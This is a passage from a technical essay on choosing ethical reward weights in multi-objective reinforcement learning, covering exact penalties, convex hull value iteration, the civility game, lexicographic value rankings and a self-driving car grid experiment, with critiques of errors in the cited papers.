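Step 4 uses the largest ratio, but an infinite list may not have one. Suppose a robot passes a pedestrian once and chooses its speed a, which can be any number from 0 to 1. Its individual reward is a, and its ethical reward is −a², because slow passing hardly bothers anyone. The only ethical policy is a = 0, so the existence condition holds.

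The robot maximises a − wa². The slope of this function is 1 − 2wa, which is zero at a = 1/(2w). For every weight of at least 1/2, that is the speed the robot chooses:

| Ethical weight | Chosen speed | Ethical reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 10 | 0.05 | −0.0025 |
| 100 | 0.005 | −0.000025 |

Increasing the weight shrinks the violation but never eliminates it, so no weight solves the embedding problem. Each speed a above zero is a rival with ratio a/a² = 1/a, which is finite but grows without limit as a approaches zero. Any weight large enough to rule out a given speed therefore still fails to rule out some slower ones.

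If the robot could choose only speeds that are multiples of 0.01, the slowest forbidden speed would have a ratio of 100, and any weight above 100 would make the robot stop. The theorem holds again, but the threshold depends on the step size the designer chooses. Steps of 0.001 would require a weight above 1,000.

If the ethical reward is −a instead, the robot maximises a − wa = a(1 − w), so any weight above 1 makes it stop, even though it still has infinitely many speeds to choose from. Finiteness is therefore sufficient but not necessary. The proof requires a limit on how much individual return a rival policy can gain per unit of ethical return lost.

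The normative reward from the previous section subtracts 1 for any violation, however slight. With that penalty, the robot would gain at most 1 by moving and lose 1 before weighting, so any weight above 1 would again be enough. But the problem can return when outcomes are random. If the norm prohibits hitting the pedestrian, and the probability of a collision at speed a is a², the expected normative reward is −a², even though every collision carries the same penalty.

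### Exact penalties

The same difference appears in constrained optimisation, where the aim is to maximise one quantity while keeping another within a limit. A common method removes the limit and instead subtracts a penalty for exceeding it. A penalty is called exact if multiplying it by some finite factor gives the same solution as the limit would. Penalties that grow with the square of the violation are generally not exact, because their slope is zero at the limit, so a very small violation adds almost no penalty. Penalties proportional to the violation can be exact if their slope is greater than the gain from relaxing the limit by one unit. In the example, that gain is 1, so the weight has to exceed 1.

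The existence theorem therefore proves, in effect, that the ethical reward acts as an exact penalty in every finite MDP with an ethical policy. Constrained MDPs are a separate approach that keeps the limit as an explicit constraint instead of turning it into a penalty.

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a related theorem for deterministic control systems, including ones with continuous states and actions. Each system has a set of failure states, such as a robot lying on the floor. Under mild assumptions, any large enough finite penalty on failure makes every optimal controller avoid failure from all states where it is still avoidable, and do the task as well as safety allows. A path in such a system either reaches failure or never does, so the controller can postpone a violation but cannot make it arbitrarily slight.

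The longer a failure is delayed, the larger the penalty must be, because discounting shrinks its effect on the return. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) derives a sufficient penalty for the case where unsafe states trap the agent permanently and it receives the penalty on every step. It compares the highest return possible after an unsafe action with the lowest return possible from staying safe. Suppose task rewards lie between 0 and 1, and failure follows ten steps after the unsafe action. Any penalty above about 1.9 per step is enough when the discount factor γ is 0.9, but it has to exceed 1,023 when γ is 0.5.

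This calculation needs only the range of the rewards, the discount factor and the delay before failure, so the designer does not have to list every rival. But the result may be far larger than necessary. Massiani and colleagues note that the exact minimum is often impossible to compute, and that an arbitrarily large penalty can cause poor exploration and numerical problems. They expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice.

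### During training and after a change

No weight prevents violations while the agent is learning. The agent learns not to throw rubbish at people by doing it and receiving the penalty, and even after it has found the right policy, its occasional random actions can break a norm. These violations harm nobody in a simulation, but they could rule the method out for a robot that learns in a real street. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review, treats ethical behaviour during training as a separate problem, known as safe reinforcement learning.

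The guarantee also applies only to the MDP from which the designer calculated the weight. Suppose the bin in the civility game were one step further away, so that the agent binned the rubbish and reached its destination one step later. With the same norms, rewards and discount factor of 0.7, the individual return of the ethical policy would fall from 0.59 to −0.59, and its ethical return from 2.4 to 1.68. Pushing the rubbish aside would still earn an individual return of 2.27. The threshold for the weight would therefore rise from 0.7 to 1.7.

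An agent that kept learning with the old weight of 0.71 would then gradually stop using the bin, because pushing the rubbish aside would have become optimal. An agent whose policy was fixed after training would not adapt, but it might carry the rubbish to where the bin used to be. If the change produced states missing from the original model, the theorem would not cover its behaviour in them.

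## Computing the smallest sufficient weight

The existence proof finds the threshold by comparing the ethical-optimal policy with every other policy. This is easy with the five policies of the opening example, but an environment with 20 states and four actions has about a trillion deterministic policies. In 2021, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues gave an algorithm that computes only the policies that are best for some weight, which are often few, and finds the threshold from those.

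### Convex hull value iteration

The algorithm builds on a method from *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria* (Barrett and Narayanan, 2008) that was derived from ordinary value iteration. Value iteration needs a complete model of the environment. For each state and action, it stores one number, which estimates the return from taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards. It improves these estimates through repeated updates called backups. A backup takes the best number in each possible next state, averages these numbers weighted by the transition probabilities, multiplies the average by γ and adds the immediate reward.

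With several rewards and no fixed weights, there is no single best number to take. Barrett and Narayanan therefore store a set of value vectors for each state and action, one for each way of continuing that is best under some weights. Their backup is:

Q(s, a) = E[r(s, a) + γ hull(all vectors in Q(s′, a′), over every action a′)]

Here r is the list of immediate rewards, s′ is the next state, and "hull" keeps only the vectors that are best for at least one weighted sum. To average over next states, the algorithm adds sets by combining each vector from one set with each vector from the other, then prunes again.

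Suppose a delivery robot takes a road that leads to a school or a market, each with probability one half. At the school it can drive straight through, with an individual return of 10 and an ethical return of 0, or give way to everyone, with returns of 2 and 10. At the market the same choices yield (6, 2) and (4, 4). That makes four combinations:

| At the school | At the market | Average returns | Best when |
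|---|---|---|---|
| Drives through | Drives through | (8, 1) | w is below 0.8 |
| Gives way | Drives through | (4, 6) | w is between 0.8 and 1 |
| Gives way | Gives way | (3, 7) | w is above 1 |
| Drives through | Gives way | (7, 2) | never |

The algorithm drops the last combination because it would need a weight above 1 to make giving way worthwhile at the market and a weight below 0.8 to make it not worthwhile at the school. If γ is 0.9 and the road itself subtracts one point of individual reward, the other three vectors become (6.2, 0.9), (2.6, 5.4) and (1.7, 6.3).

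Suppose the robot could also take a second road, whose only vector is (4, 3). None of the other three vectors beats (4, 3) on both returns, but the algorithm drops it too when it pools the two roads, because (4, 3) lies below the straight line between the first two vectors.

For any fixed weights, choosing the highest-scoring vector on both sides of the equation gives the ordinary backup. Barrett and Narayanan use this to prove that one run of their algorithm finds the optimal policies for all weights. They tested it on a grid where an agent gathers two resources and tries to avoid enemies. Six policies covered every non-negative weighting of the three rewards.

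### From the hull to the weight

The 2021 embedding algorithm has three steps:

1. Compute the part of the convex hull that is optimal for weights of the form (1, w, w), with the same w on the normative and evaluative rewards.
2. From these policies, select the ones with the highest VN + VE in every state. Given the existence condition, they are the ethical-optimal policies.
3. Find a weight at which an ethical-optimal policy scores strictly higher than every other policy on the list, in every state.

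The third step produces one inequality for each rival and state. Since w is the only unknown, each inequality sets a lower bound on w, and the largest bound is the threshold.

The algorithm assumes the existence condition holds and doesn't test it. In the garden example, it would select the policy that crosses the garden and still return a weight. The designer has to check VN and VE separately.

In 2022, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues simplified the third step by comparing the ethical-optimal vector only with the "second-best" one, which has the next-highest ethical return on the hull. A graph of scores against w shows why this is enough. Each policy's score is a straight line that starts at its individual return and has its ethical return as its slope. The best score at each weight follows the upper edge of these lines. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024)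 proves that this best score is a convex function of the weights in each state, so its slope never decreases as w grows. The optimal policy therefore changes to ones with successively higher ethical returns, and the last change is from the second-highest on the hull to the highest.

The second-best vector must come from the hull. In the opening example, policy B has the next-highest ethical return after C, and the two have equal scores at w = 0.5, but B is not on the hull. The second-best vector on the hull belongs to A, which never gives way and ties with C at w = 0.8. A designer who sorted all the policies by ethical return might choose a weight of 0.6, and the robot would never give way.

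The shortcut also depends on having only two objectives, because the hull is then a chain of vectors and the one at the ethical end has a single neighbour. With three objectives, a vector can have many neighbours, any of which might determine the weights.

Each state has its own hull and crossing point, so the designer has to take the largest threshold over all states. On the robot's road, the school needs a weight above 0.8 and the market needs a weight above 1. With a weight of 0.9, the robot would give way at the school but not at the market.

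*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* describes the result as the minimum weight that guarantees ethical-optimal behaviour. Strictly speaking, the algorithm finds a threshold, and the designer has to choose a weight above it.

By this point the designer also has the ethical-optimal policy, since it is one of the policies on the hull. They could install it in the agent and skip the learning. The weight is more useful when the designer controls the rewards but not the learner, or when the agent will keep learning after deployment.

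### The public civility game in numbers

In the 2021 version of the civility game, the agent receives 20 points when it is at its destination and loses one point on every other step, on top of the ethical rewards of −10 for hitting the other agent, whose behaviour is fixed, and 10 for using the bin. From the starting state, the partial hull contains three policies:

| Policy | V0 | VN | VE | Best when |
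|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical: throws the rubbish at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | w is below 0.24 |
| Regimented: pushes it aside, hitting nobody | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | w is between 0.24 and 0.7 |
| Ethical: takes it to the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | w is above 0.7 |

These numbers are consistent with a discount factor of 0.7, the value reported in 2022, and with journeys on which the agent loses a point on three, four or five steps before it arrives. For the first policy, the return is −1 − 0.7 − 0.49 + 0.343 × 20 = 4.67. The ethical return of 2.4 is 10 × 0.7⁴, so the agent visits the bin on the fifth step.

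The first threshold is w = 0.24, where 4.67 − 10w equals 2.27. The second is w = 0.7, as found earlier. Between the two, the agent obeys the norm but leaves the rubbish lying about.

The threshold of 0.7 comes from comparing the regimented and ethical policies, which earn the same rewards for the first four steps. On the fifth step, the regimented agent arrives and receives 20. The ethical agent receives −1 + 10w on that step and its 20 points one step later, when discounting reduces them to 14. The two returns are equal when 20 = 13 + 10w, so the weighted bonus must exceed the 7 points the agent loses by detouring to the bin. This loss depends heavily on the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, the later arrival would still be worth 18, the agent would lose 3 points, and the threshold would be 0.3.

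The Q-learning experiment supports the claim that a weight of 0.71 is enough. It doesn't test whether a smaller weight would also work, because Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues report no run at a weight such as 0.69, where the agent is expected to push the rubbish aside.

The worked solution also covers only the starting state, although the algorithm requires every state to be checked. If the game has a state one step further from the bin, the threshold there is the 1.7 calculated earlier. With a weight of 0.71, an agent that somehow ended up in that state would do better by leaving the rubbish.

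### The same game with smaller rewards

In the 2022 paper, the ethical rewards of the civility game are −1 and 1 instead of −10 and 10, and the threshold is 7 instead of 0.7. The ethical problem is the same, because the learner receives only the product of weight and reward, and a bonus of 10 with a weight of 0.7 gives the same 7 points as a bonus of 1 with a weight of 7. A weight therefore has meaning only relative to the scale of the rewards it multiplies.

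The hull differs in other ways as well:

| Policy in the 2022 version | Individual return | Ethical return | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | 4.67 | −0.5 | w is below 5.2 |
| Regimented | 1.43 | 0.12 | w is between 5.2 and 7 |
| Ethical | 0.59 | 0.24 | w is above 7 |

In this version, the other agent has a 50% chance of standing still at the start, which fits an average penalty of half a point for throwing the rubbish. The regimented policy now has the same returns as an agent that uses the bin half the time. As in the workshop version of the game, these returns lie halfway along the line between the returns for pushing the rubbish aside and those for binning it, so they don't change the threshold.

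The change of scale seems to have caused an error in the paper. It calculates a weight of 7.1, but its description of the learning experiment gives a weight of 0.71 and an ethical return that settles at 2.4 instead of 0.24. The 0.71 and 2.4 belong to the 2021 rewards, which the experiment probably used. If someone repeated the experiment from the text, with the 2022 rewards and a weight of 0.71, the agent would learn to throw rubbish at the other agent, because the unethical policy scores about 4.3, the regimented one 1.5 and the ethical one 0.8.

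Reward scale also matters when designers search for a weight by trial and error. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* traces the trade-off between task return and violations with ethical weights of 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10. In the civility game with the 2021 rewards, an optimal agent would throw the rubbish at 0.1, push it aside at 0.3 and use the bin at 1, 3 and 10. With the 2022 rewards, it would throw the rubbish at every weight except 10, so a designer who tried weights only up to 3 might conclude that weighting does not work.

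### Choosing a margin above the threshold

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues want the smallest weight because it changes the original environment the least. Above the threshold, the size of the weight makes no difference to a perfect learner, since the optimal policies are the same at 0.71 as at 71.

A very large weight can make the task rewards too small, relative to the total, for an imperfect learner to detect. With the 2021 rewards and a weight of 100, the ethical policy scores about 241. An agent that bins the rubbish and then wastes a step on the way to its destination loses about 1.2 points, or half a per cent of its score. At a weight of 0.71, the same wasted step lowers the score by about half. If the errors in a learner's estimates grow with the size of the returns, it may never learn to avoid the wasted step at the larger weight.

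A weight just above the threshold has the opposite problem, since at 0.71 the ethical policy leads the regimented one by only 0.024. In general, with w₀ as the weight at which a rival ties with the ethical-optimal policy:

lead over the rival = (w − w₀) × ethical gap

For a lead of m over that rival, the designer needs a weight of w₀ + m / gap. In the civility game the gap is 2.4, so a lead of 0.5 requires a weight of 0.7 + 0.5/2.4, or about 0.91. The weighted bonus for using the bin rises only modestly, from 7.1 points to 9.1, while the lead becomes about twenty times as large.

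The lead a designer needs depends on the learner's accuracy. If every estimated score is within δ of the true one, the agent can prefer the wrong policy only when the right policy's lead is at most 2δ. With a lead of 0.5, each estimate can therefore be off by almost 0.25, but at a weight of 0.71 each must be accurate to within 0.012.

In the 2022 version, the gap between the ethical and regimented policies is only 0.12, so a weight of 7.1 gives the ethical policy a lead of 0.012, half the 2021 figure. The paper's own check doubles the apparent lead because it adds the extra weight only to the ethical policy's score. A lead of 0.5 would need a weight of about 11.2.

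Discounting shrinks the net gain from a good deed that is many steps away. At a weight of 0.71, the agent gains 0.1 points more than it loses on the step when it uses the bin. Discounted back to the start, four steps earlier, this net gain is 0.024. Another four steps would reduce it to about 0.006. An agent that has to plan a long way ahead needs a wider margin above the threshold, even if the threshold stays the same.

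The second-best vector is no longer enough to compute the weight when the designer requires the ethical policy to lead by a margin. Suppose the robot in the opening example should prefer C, the policy of giving way everywhere, by at least 5 points. This needs a weight of (8 + 5)/10 = 1.3 against A and (3 + 5)/6, or about 1.33, against B. B determines the weight here because it gives up less ethical return than A. It had no influence on the threshold without the margin, and a hull algorithm would have dropped it because it isn't on the hull.

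### Cost and faster exact methods

Multiplying a set of vectors by γ and adding a reward takes time proportional to n, the number of vectors in the set. Combining sets takes longer and, according to Barrett and Narayanan, can multiply the running time of ordinary value iteration by up to n^(2⌊d/2⌋), where d is the number of rewards and ⌊d/2⌋ is half of d, rounded down. With four rewards the factor is n⁴. Faster routines exist for two and three rewards, and Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues put the factor for their algorithm at n log n, which is small for the three policies of the civility game but on the order of 10,000 for a thousand policies.

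Nobody knows n in advance. In the worst case that Barrett and Narayanan describe, every deterministic policy is optimal for some weights, and the algorithm lists them all. Barrett and Narayanan reduce the work by computing only part of the hull, as the embedding algorithm does. Requiring all d weights to be positive reduces the computation needed for the hull by a factor of about 2ᵈ on average.

Adding objectives can make the hull grow very quickly. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) constructs a problem with d objectives and d yes-or-no choices, each affecting a different objective. If weights can be negative as well as positive, all 2ᵈ combinations are best for some weights, so a library covering them needs 2ᵈ policies. With only two objectives, the hull stays much smaller. If the delivery robot faced ten separate choices like those at the school and the market,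 there would be 1,024 combinations but at most 11 on the hull, because each choice switches only once as w increases.

More recent methods use the hull's geometry. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, prove that deterministic policies at neighbouring corners of the Pareto front almost always differ in only one state. Their algorithm solves one ordinary MDP to find a first corner. It then evaluates every policy that differs from this one by a single action, finds the neighbouring corners among them, and repeats the process from there. In their tests, which had only five or eight states, it was faster than Optimistic Linear Support, an older method that solves a new MDP for every corner. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, extend the geometry to agents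 judged by their average cost per step instead of a discounted return. They show that a corner has at most as many Pareto-optimal neighbours as there are single-action changes to its policy, which is 60 for 20 states and four actions.

The ethical weight requires even less than this, since it depends on only one corner of the hull. By the Bellman equation, a policy is optimal exactly when no single change of action, followed by a return to the policy, raises its score in any state. A designer with a complete model can therefore find the threshold without computing a hull:

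1. Solve the MDP for the ethical reward alone. This gives the highest possible ethical return in each state.
2. Keep only the actions that preserve this return, and solve the MDP again for the individual reward. This gives the ethical-optimal policy.
3. For each action discarded in the second step, calculate how much individual return the agent gains, and how much ethical return it loses, by taking that action once and then following the ethical-optimal policy. The largest ratio of gain to loss is the threshold, or zero if no discarded action brings a gain.

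In the civility game, the largest ratio at the start is again 0.7, for pushing the rubbish aside. The whole procedure takes about as much computation as ordinary value iteration run twice. It also remains exact when several actions tie, a case Li and colleagues exclude with "almost always". Ties happen easily when a designer writes rewards of −1, 0 and 1 by hand. To guarantee a lead of m over each discarded action, the designer adds m to every gain before dividing. The hull is still useful for seeing how the agent would behave at weights that are too low.

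Small numerical errors can affect both approaches. Value iteration stops when its estimates are close enough, so two actions with the same ethical return may appear to differ by a millionth. If one of them earns an extra point of individual return, the calculated ratio is a million. The designer has to treat very small differences as ties, at the risk of overlooking a real ethical difference of the same size. Both approaches also need the transition probabilities for every state and action, which a designer can write down for a small grid but not for a real street.

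## Ranking several moral values in one reward

The weights computed so far balance an agent's task against a single moral value. Some agents need more than one. A self-driving car, for example, has to protect pedestrians and give its passengers a smooth ride, and the two can conflict. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues extended the method to any number of moral values in the workshop paper *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (2023). The later version, published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2026, replaces "guaranteeing" in the title with "provably incentivising", which describes the result better because a learner may not reach the optimum.

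### Value systems

A value system is a set of moral values with a total order, so for any two values, one ranks above the other. The designer starts with a society's value system and adds the agent's task as one more value, called achievement. The name comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose list of ten basic human values includes achievement, meaning personal success through competence.

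Achievement may never rank first, because the authors hold that the end does not justify the means. They write that achievement should always rank below higher ethical standards, such as doing no harm. But their formal condition requires only that some value rank above achievement. A car could therefore rank comfort first, achievement second and safety last. It would take the fastest of the smoothest routes and consider pedestrians only to break ties.

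Each value has one reward, which is positive for praiseworthy actions, negative for blameworthy ones and zero for the rest. This single reward replaces the earlier split into normative and evaluative rewards, so a good deed can again make up for a bad one within the same value. The aim is now to find the policy that comes first in a lexicographic ordering, which compares returns from the highest-ranked value down, so gains on a lower-ranked value cannot make up for losses on a higher-ranked one.

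Every finite MDP has such a policy, so the existence condition is no longer necessary. The delivery robot in the earlier example can leave its depot only by driving over a flower bed or blocking a wheelchair ramp. If access for disabled people ranks above care for property, the robot drives over the flower bed, even if that takes longer. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues call this policy ethical, although it breaks a norm and would not have counted as ethical under their 2022 definition.

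### From a ranking to a set of weights

The central theorem is that in any finite MDP with several rewards, and for any lexicographic ordering of them, there are positive weights whose weighted sum has only lexicographically best policies as its optima. The proof is by induction on the number of rewards:

1. With two rewards, the proof for a single moral value applies. A large enough weight on the higher reward is sufficient.
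2. With n rewards, set the highest one aside. Assume that suitable weights exist for the other n − 1, and use them to merge those rewards into one.
3. Two rewards now remain, the merged one and the highest one, and step 1 supplies the last weight.

Step 2 has a gap as printed. The weights for the lower rewards are only known to pick the best policy overall, but the proof needs them to pick the best policy among those that are already best on the highest reward. Suppose a car ranks safety first, comfort second and achievement third, and has three routes with these invented returns:

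| Route | Safety | Comfort | Achievement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through a crowd | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Back streets | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Main road | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The back streets are lexicographically best. When only comfort and achievement count, the route through the crowd is best, and equal weights select it, with 10 points against 5 for the main road and 2 for the back streets. So equal weights meet the assumption in step 2. But adding safety raises the scores of the main road and the back streets by the same amount, so the main road stays ahead of the back streets however large the safety weight is.

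The theorem is still true, and the repair is to discard every action that lowers the highest return, then choose the lower weights in the smaller MDP that remains, which is also finite. In the example, the first step removes the crowded route, and comfort needs a weight above 4 for the back streets to beat the main road. With a comfort weight of 5, the back streets score 10, the main road 9 and the crowded route 30, so safety needs a weight above 20.

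### Why the classical result on utility does not apply

Economists have long known that some lexicographic preferences have no utility function, linear or otherwise. Suppose someone ranks pairs (x, y) of real numbers from 0 to 1 by x first, and by y only when the x's are equal. A utility function u would have to assign each x its own interval, from u(x, 0) to u(x, 1), and none of these intervals could overlap. Every interval contains a rational number, so each x could be matched with a different rational number. This is impossible because the rational numbers can be put in a list and the real numbers from 0 to 1 cannot.

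A finite MDP has only finitely many deterministic policies, so numbers can represent any ranking of them. Stochastic policies form a continuum, however, and the classical result applies to them. The theorem still holds because it concerns only the highest-ranked policy.

In the opening example of the robot with five policies, any weight above 0.8 on the ethical return makes policy C, which gives way everywhere, the top-ranked policy. Ranking mixtures of policies can require a much larger weight. Tossing a coin between A and C gives an average individual return of 6 and an ethical return of 5, while choosing E on 30% of days and D on the rest gives 3.1 and 5.1. The second mixture ranks higher if ethics comes first, but the weighted sum agrees only if the weight is above 29. For a mixture of D and E with an ethical return of 5.01, the weight has to exceed about 286. No finite weight is large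 enough for every such pair.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents algorithms that learn a ranking without weights, and uses Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics as an example of a ranked task. It argues that there is generally no straightforward way to write a single reward for such a task that never encourages the agent to put a less important objective first. This is compatible with the theorem, because the theorem's weights are for one known environment and someone has to compute them from its details. Even in that environment, the weights can rank every policy except the best incorrectly.

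### Picking the best action and reproducing the ranking

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues illustrate their definition with a single state and four actions, each with a reward for three values. The third value ranks highest, followed by the first and then the second. The last three columns give the weighted sums for three sets of weights. The first two sets come from their paper, and the third, with equal weights, is added here for comparison.

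| Action | Rewards | Weights (10, 1, 100) | Weights (3, 1, 4) | Weights (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (5, 4, −1) | −46 | 15 | 8 |
| a₂ | (1, −2, 8) | 808 | 33 | 7 |
| a₃ | (4, 3, 8) | 843 | 47 | 15 |
| a₄ | (5, 3, 2) | 253 | 26 | 10 |

The lexicographic ranking is a₃, a₂, a₄, a₁. Both of the authors' sets of weights reproduce this full ranking. Equal weights also rank a₃ first, which is all the embedding problem requires, but they put a₂ last instead of second.

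If the first two weights are 1, a₃ comes first once the third weight exceeds 2/9 (about 0.22). Reproducing the ranking also requires putting a₂ ahead of a₄, so the third weight must exceed 1.5.

The rest of the ranking doesn't matter to an agent that always has all four actions, but it does if a₃ becomes unavailable after the designer has fixed the weights. With equal weights, the agent then switches to a₄ and gets a reward of 2 for the most important value, although a₂ would give it 8. With weights of (10, 1, 100), it switches to a₂.

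### Finding small weights by linear programming

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues look for small weights because they assume that the designer has to give something up to provide ethical rewards. With one moral value, they could compare the best policy with its single neighbour on the convex hull. With several values, they may have to compare it with many other policies, and raising one weight can reduce how large another must be.

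Linear programming is a standard technique for such problems. It minimises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to inequalities that are also linear in those unknowns. The algorithm computes the part of the hull that is optimal for positive weights, sorts those policies lexicographically and takes the first. Let V* be the list of returns of this policy, one per value, and let w · V stand for the weighted sum of a list V. The linear programme is:

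minimise w · V*

subject to w · V* ≥ w · V + ε for every rival V on the hull

with every weight positive and the weight on achievement equal to 1

Here ε is a small positive number that rules out ties. The inequalities apply only to the agent's possible starting states, so a designer who wants the guarantee to hold from every state has to include every state among them.

In the four-action example, let the first value be achievement. Action a₂ can be ignored because a₃ is at least as good on every value. The other two competing actions give the inequalities 6w₃ ≥ 1 + ε and 9w₃ ≥ 1 + w₂ + ε, and the quantity to minimise is 4 + 3w₂ + 8w₃. In the solution, w₃ is just over 1/6 and w₂ is as close to zero as the solver allows, so the most important value gets about a sixth of the weight of the agent's own task. Weights that solve the embedding problem need not follow the order of importance, because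 they depend on how much the available policies differ on each value.

However, the programme minimises the score of the best policy, not the weights. This works in the example because all the returns of a₃ are positive. If the best policy has a return of zero for some value, the weight on that value doesn't affect the score, so a weight of a million is as good a solution as the smallest one. If the return for the top value is negative because some harm is unavoidable, a larger weight always lowers the score and never violates an inequality, so the programme has no finite solution. Minimising the sum of the weights would avoid both problems.

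### The autonomous car

The car experiment takes place on a small grid with two pedestrians and some bumpy areas. At each step, the car moves up, left or right by zero, one or two cells. The pedestrians walk counter-clockwise, choose at random which crossing to use and sometimes pause. For achievement, the car receives 14 points on arrival and loses one on each step before that. It loses ten points of safety for hitting a pedestrian and ten points of comfort for driving over a bump.

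Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues ranked safety first, comfort second and achievement third. From the starting state, the hull contained 14 policies. They report the returns of two:

| Policy | Achievement | Comfort | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises achievement alone | 10 | −20 | −7.5 |
| Lexicographically best | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The first policy drives over two bumps and hits an average of 0.75 pedestrians per trip. The second avoids all harm and arrives about four steps later. The algorithm computed weights of 1 for achievement, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety. A car trained with plain Q-learning on the weighted sum settled at returns of 6, 0 and 0.

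With these weights, the car loses 7.5 points for a bump and 5.5 for a collision, so comfort counts for more than safety even though the designer ranked safety first. This makes no difference on this grid, because the car can avoid both. But if roadworks meant the car had to choose between one bump and one certain collision, on routes that were otherwise equal, and it kept learning from these rewards, it would learn to hit the pedestrian.

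The linear programme cannot prevent this. The best policy has a return of zero for both safety and comfort, so its score is 6 whatever the two weights are, and the programme does not favour a weight of 0.55 over 55. A safety weight of 5.5 would raise the penalty for a collision to 55 points without changing the learned behaviour on this grid, because no other policy has a higher safety return.

The experiment also barely tests conflicts between moral values, because one policy is best for both safety and comfort, so swapping those two values would not change the result. In the 2026 article, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues report that the car's behaviour depends on the order of the values. On the 2023 grid, reordering the values could change the behaviour only if achievement moved up the ranking. With safety first and achievement second, for example, the car would drive over bumps whenever this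 saved time without endangering anyone.

### The cost of more values

To measure how computing time grows, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues used WalkRoom, an artificial grid with one dimension per value. Moving along a dimension incurs a penalty for the corresponding value, so the best policy reaches a goal with as little movement as possible along the highest-ranked dimensions. They tried two to nine values and grids two to nine cells wide, running each combination ten times on a 12-core computer. Half of the 64 combinations took at most ten seconds, while 13 took more than ten hours, including almost all with more than seven values.

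For grids seven cells wide, nearly all the time went into computing the hull:

| Values | States | Seconds for the hull | Seconds per 1,000 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 5.8 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 16,807 | 49 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 117,649 | 696 | 5.9 |
| 7 | 823,543 | 17,272 | 21 |

The last row shows the main result, in which learning with seven values and almost a million states took under five hours. The authors conclude that computation time grows exponentially with the number of values. Their figures show that much of this growth comes from the design of WalkRoom, where each extra value multiplies the number of states by seven. The time per state rose about ninefold between four and seven values, partly because the agent can move in more directions. Adding a value to an existing environment would not add any states, so computation time should rise less steeply there than the totals suggest.

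Sorting the policies and solving the linear programme took about 13 milliseconds at the largest size in the table. The hull contains the best policy for every possible order, so if people change their minds about the ranking, only these two steps have to be repeated. Seven values can be ranked in 4,320 orders in which achievement does not come first, and a designer could compute weights for all of them in about a minute.

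A designer who has a complete model and a single fixed ranking can avoid computing the convex hull here too, because the procedure at the end of the previous section extends to several values. The designer solves one ordinary MDP per value, from the top of the ranking down, each time keeping only the actions that preserve the returns found so far. The designer then calculates the weights from the bottom up, using the same ratio of gain to loss at each level. These weights may not be the smallest possible, but the computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of values.

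### Should a small gain outweigh any loss?

In a lexicographic ordering, even the smallest improvement in a higher value justifies any sacrifice of the lower ones. The car experiment doesn't show how extreme this is, because the car can avoid all risk by taking a route only four steps longer. If every route carried a one-in-a-million chance of hitting someone, and the penalty were ten points, driving would have a safety return of −0.00001. Staying parked would have a return of zero, so it would be the best policy when safety is ranked first.

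The weight calculation does not prevent this outcome. If the trip earns 6 points of achievement and standing still loses 20, the car gives up 26 points to avoid a safety loss of 0.00001, and the algorithm finds that safety needs a weight above 2.6 million. A designer who sees such a high threshold can at least infer that, somewhere in the environment, the ranking makes the agent give up a great deal for a negligible gain.

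Strict ranking also tends to limit the effect of the lower values, because they matter only when policies tie exactly on every value above them. Ties are common when the top value consists of a few prohibitions that many policies fully satisfy. But when the rewards are finely graded, or chance affects the outcome, a single policy may be best for the top value, and then comfort and achievement have no influence.

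Many ethicists would object to any fixed order of values. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that ethicists treat the four main principles of bioethics (autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice) as "prima facie" of equal importance, meaning that none takes priority until one looks at the particular case. They reply that it is common to prioritise some of them in a specific application. But cases also differ within an application. A hospital robot that ranks autonomy above beneficence will respect a patient's refusal even when a small intrusion would prevent a fatal overdose. If it ranks beneficence first, it will override a refusal even for a trivial health benefit. A ranking fixed for the whole environment cannot produce sensible behaviour in both cases unless the designer writes exceptions into the definitions of the values.

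The ranking is easier to defend when the top value is a firm prohibition, such as never stealing from a shop, that the agent can respect with only a moderate loss on its other objectives. People can also agree on an order of values more easily than on how much comfort a given amount of safety is worth. And for some agents, no delivery bonus should be large enough to outweigh a higher-ranked value.

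Other work from the same institute does not rank the values. In *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir (2025) design protocols for organisations such as fire departments, whose values include professionalism and teamwork. They consider it difficult to define a function that combines such values correctly, and assume only that improving one value without reducing the others is always welcome. Their method computes the whole Pareto front and lets the organisation's decision-makers choose from it. The decision-makers could pick a compromise that no ranking would select, such as a protocol slightly below the maximum on one value and much better on the rest.

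*Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests setting a minimum for each value and selecting policies that meet all of them. If the maximum acceptable risk were one collision in a million trips, the parked car could leave, and its policy could then be improved for comfort and speed within that limit. Somebody would have to choose and defend that figure. A strict ranking avoids this decision by treating every risk above the lowest possible as unacceptable.

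## Environments in which several agents learn to act ethically

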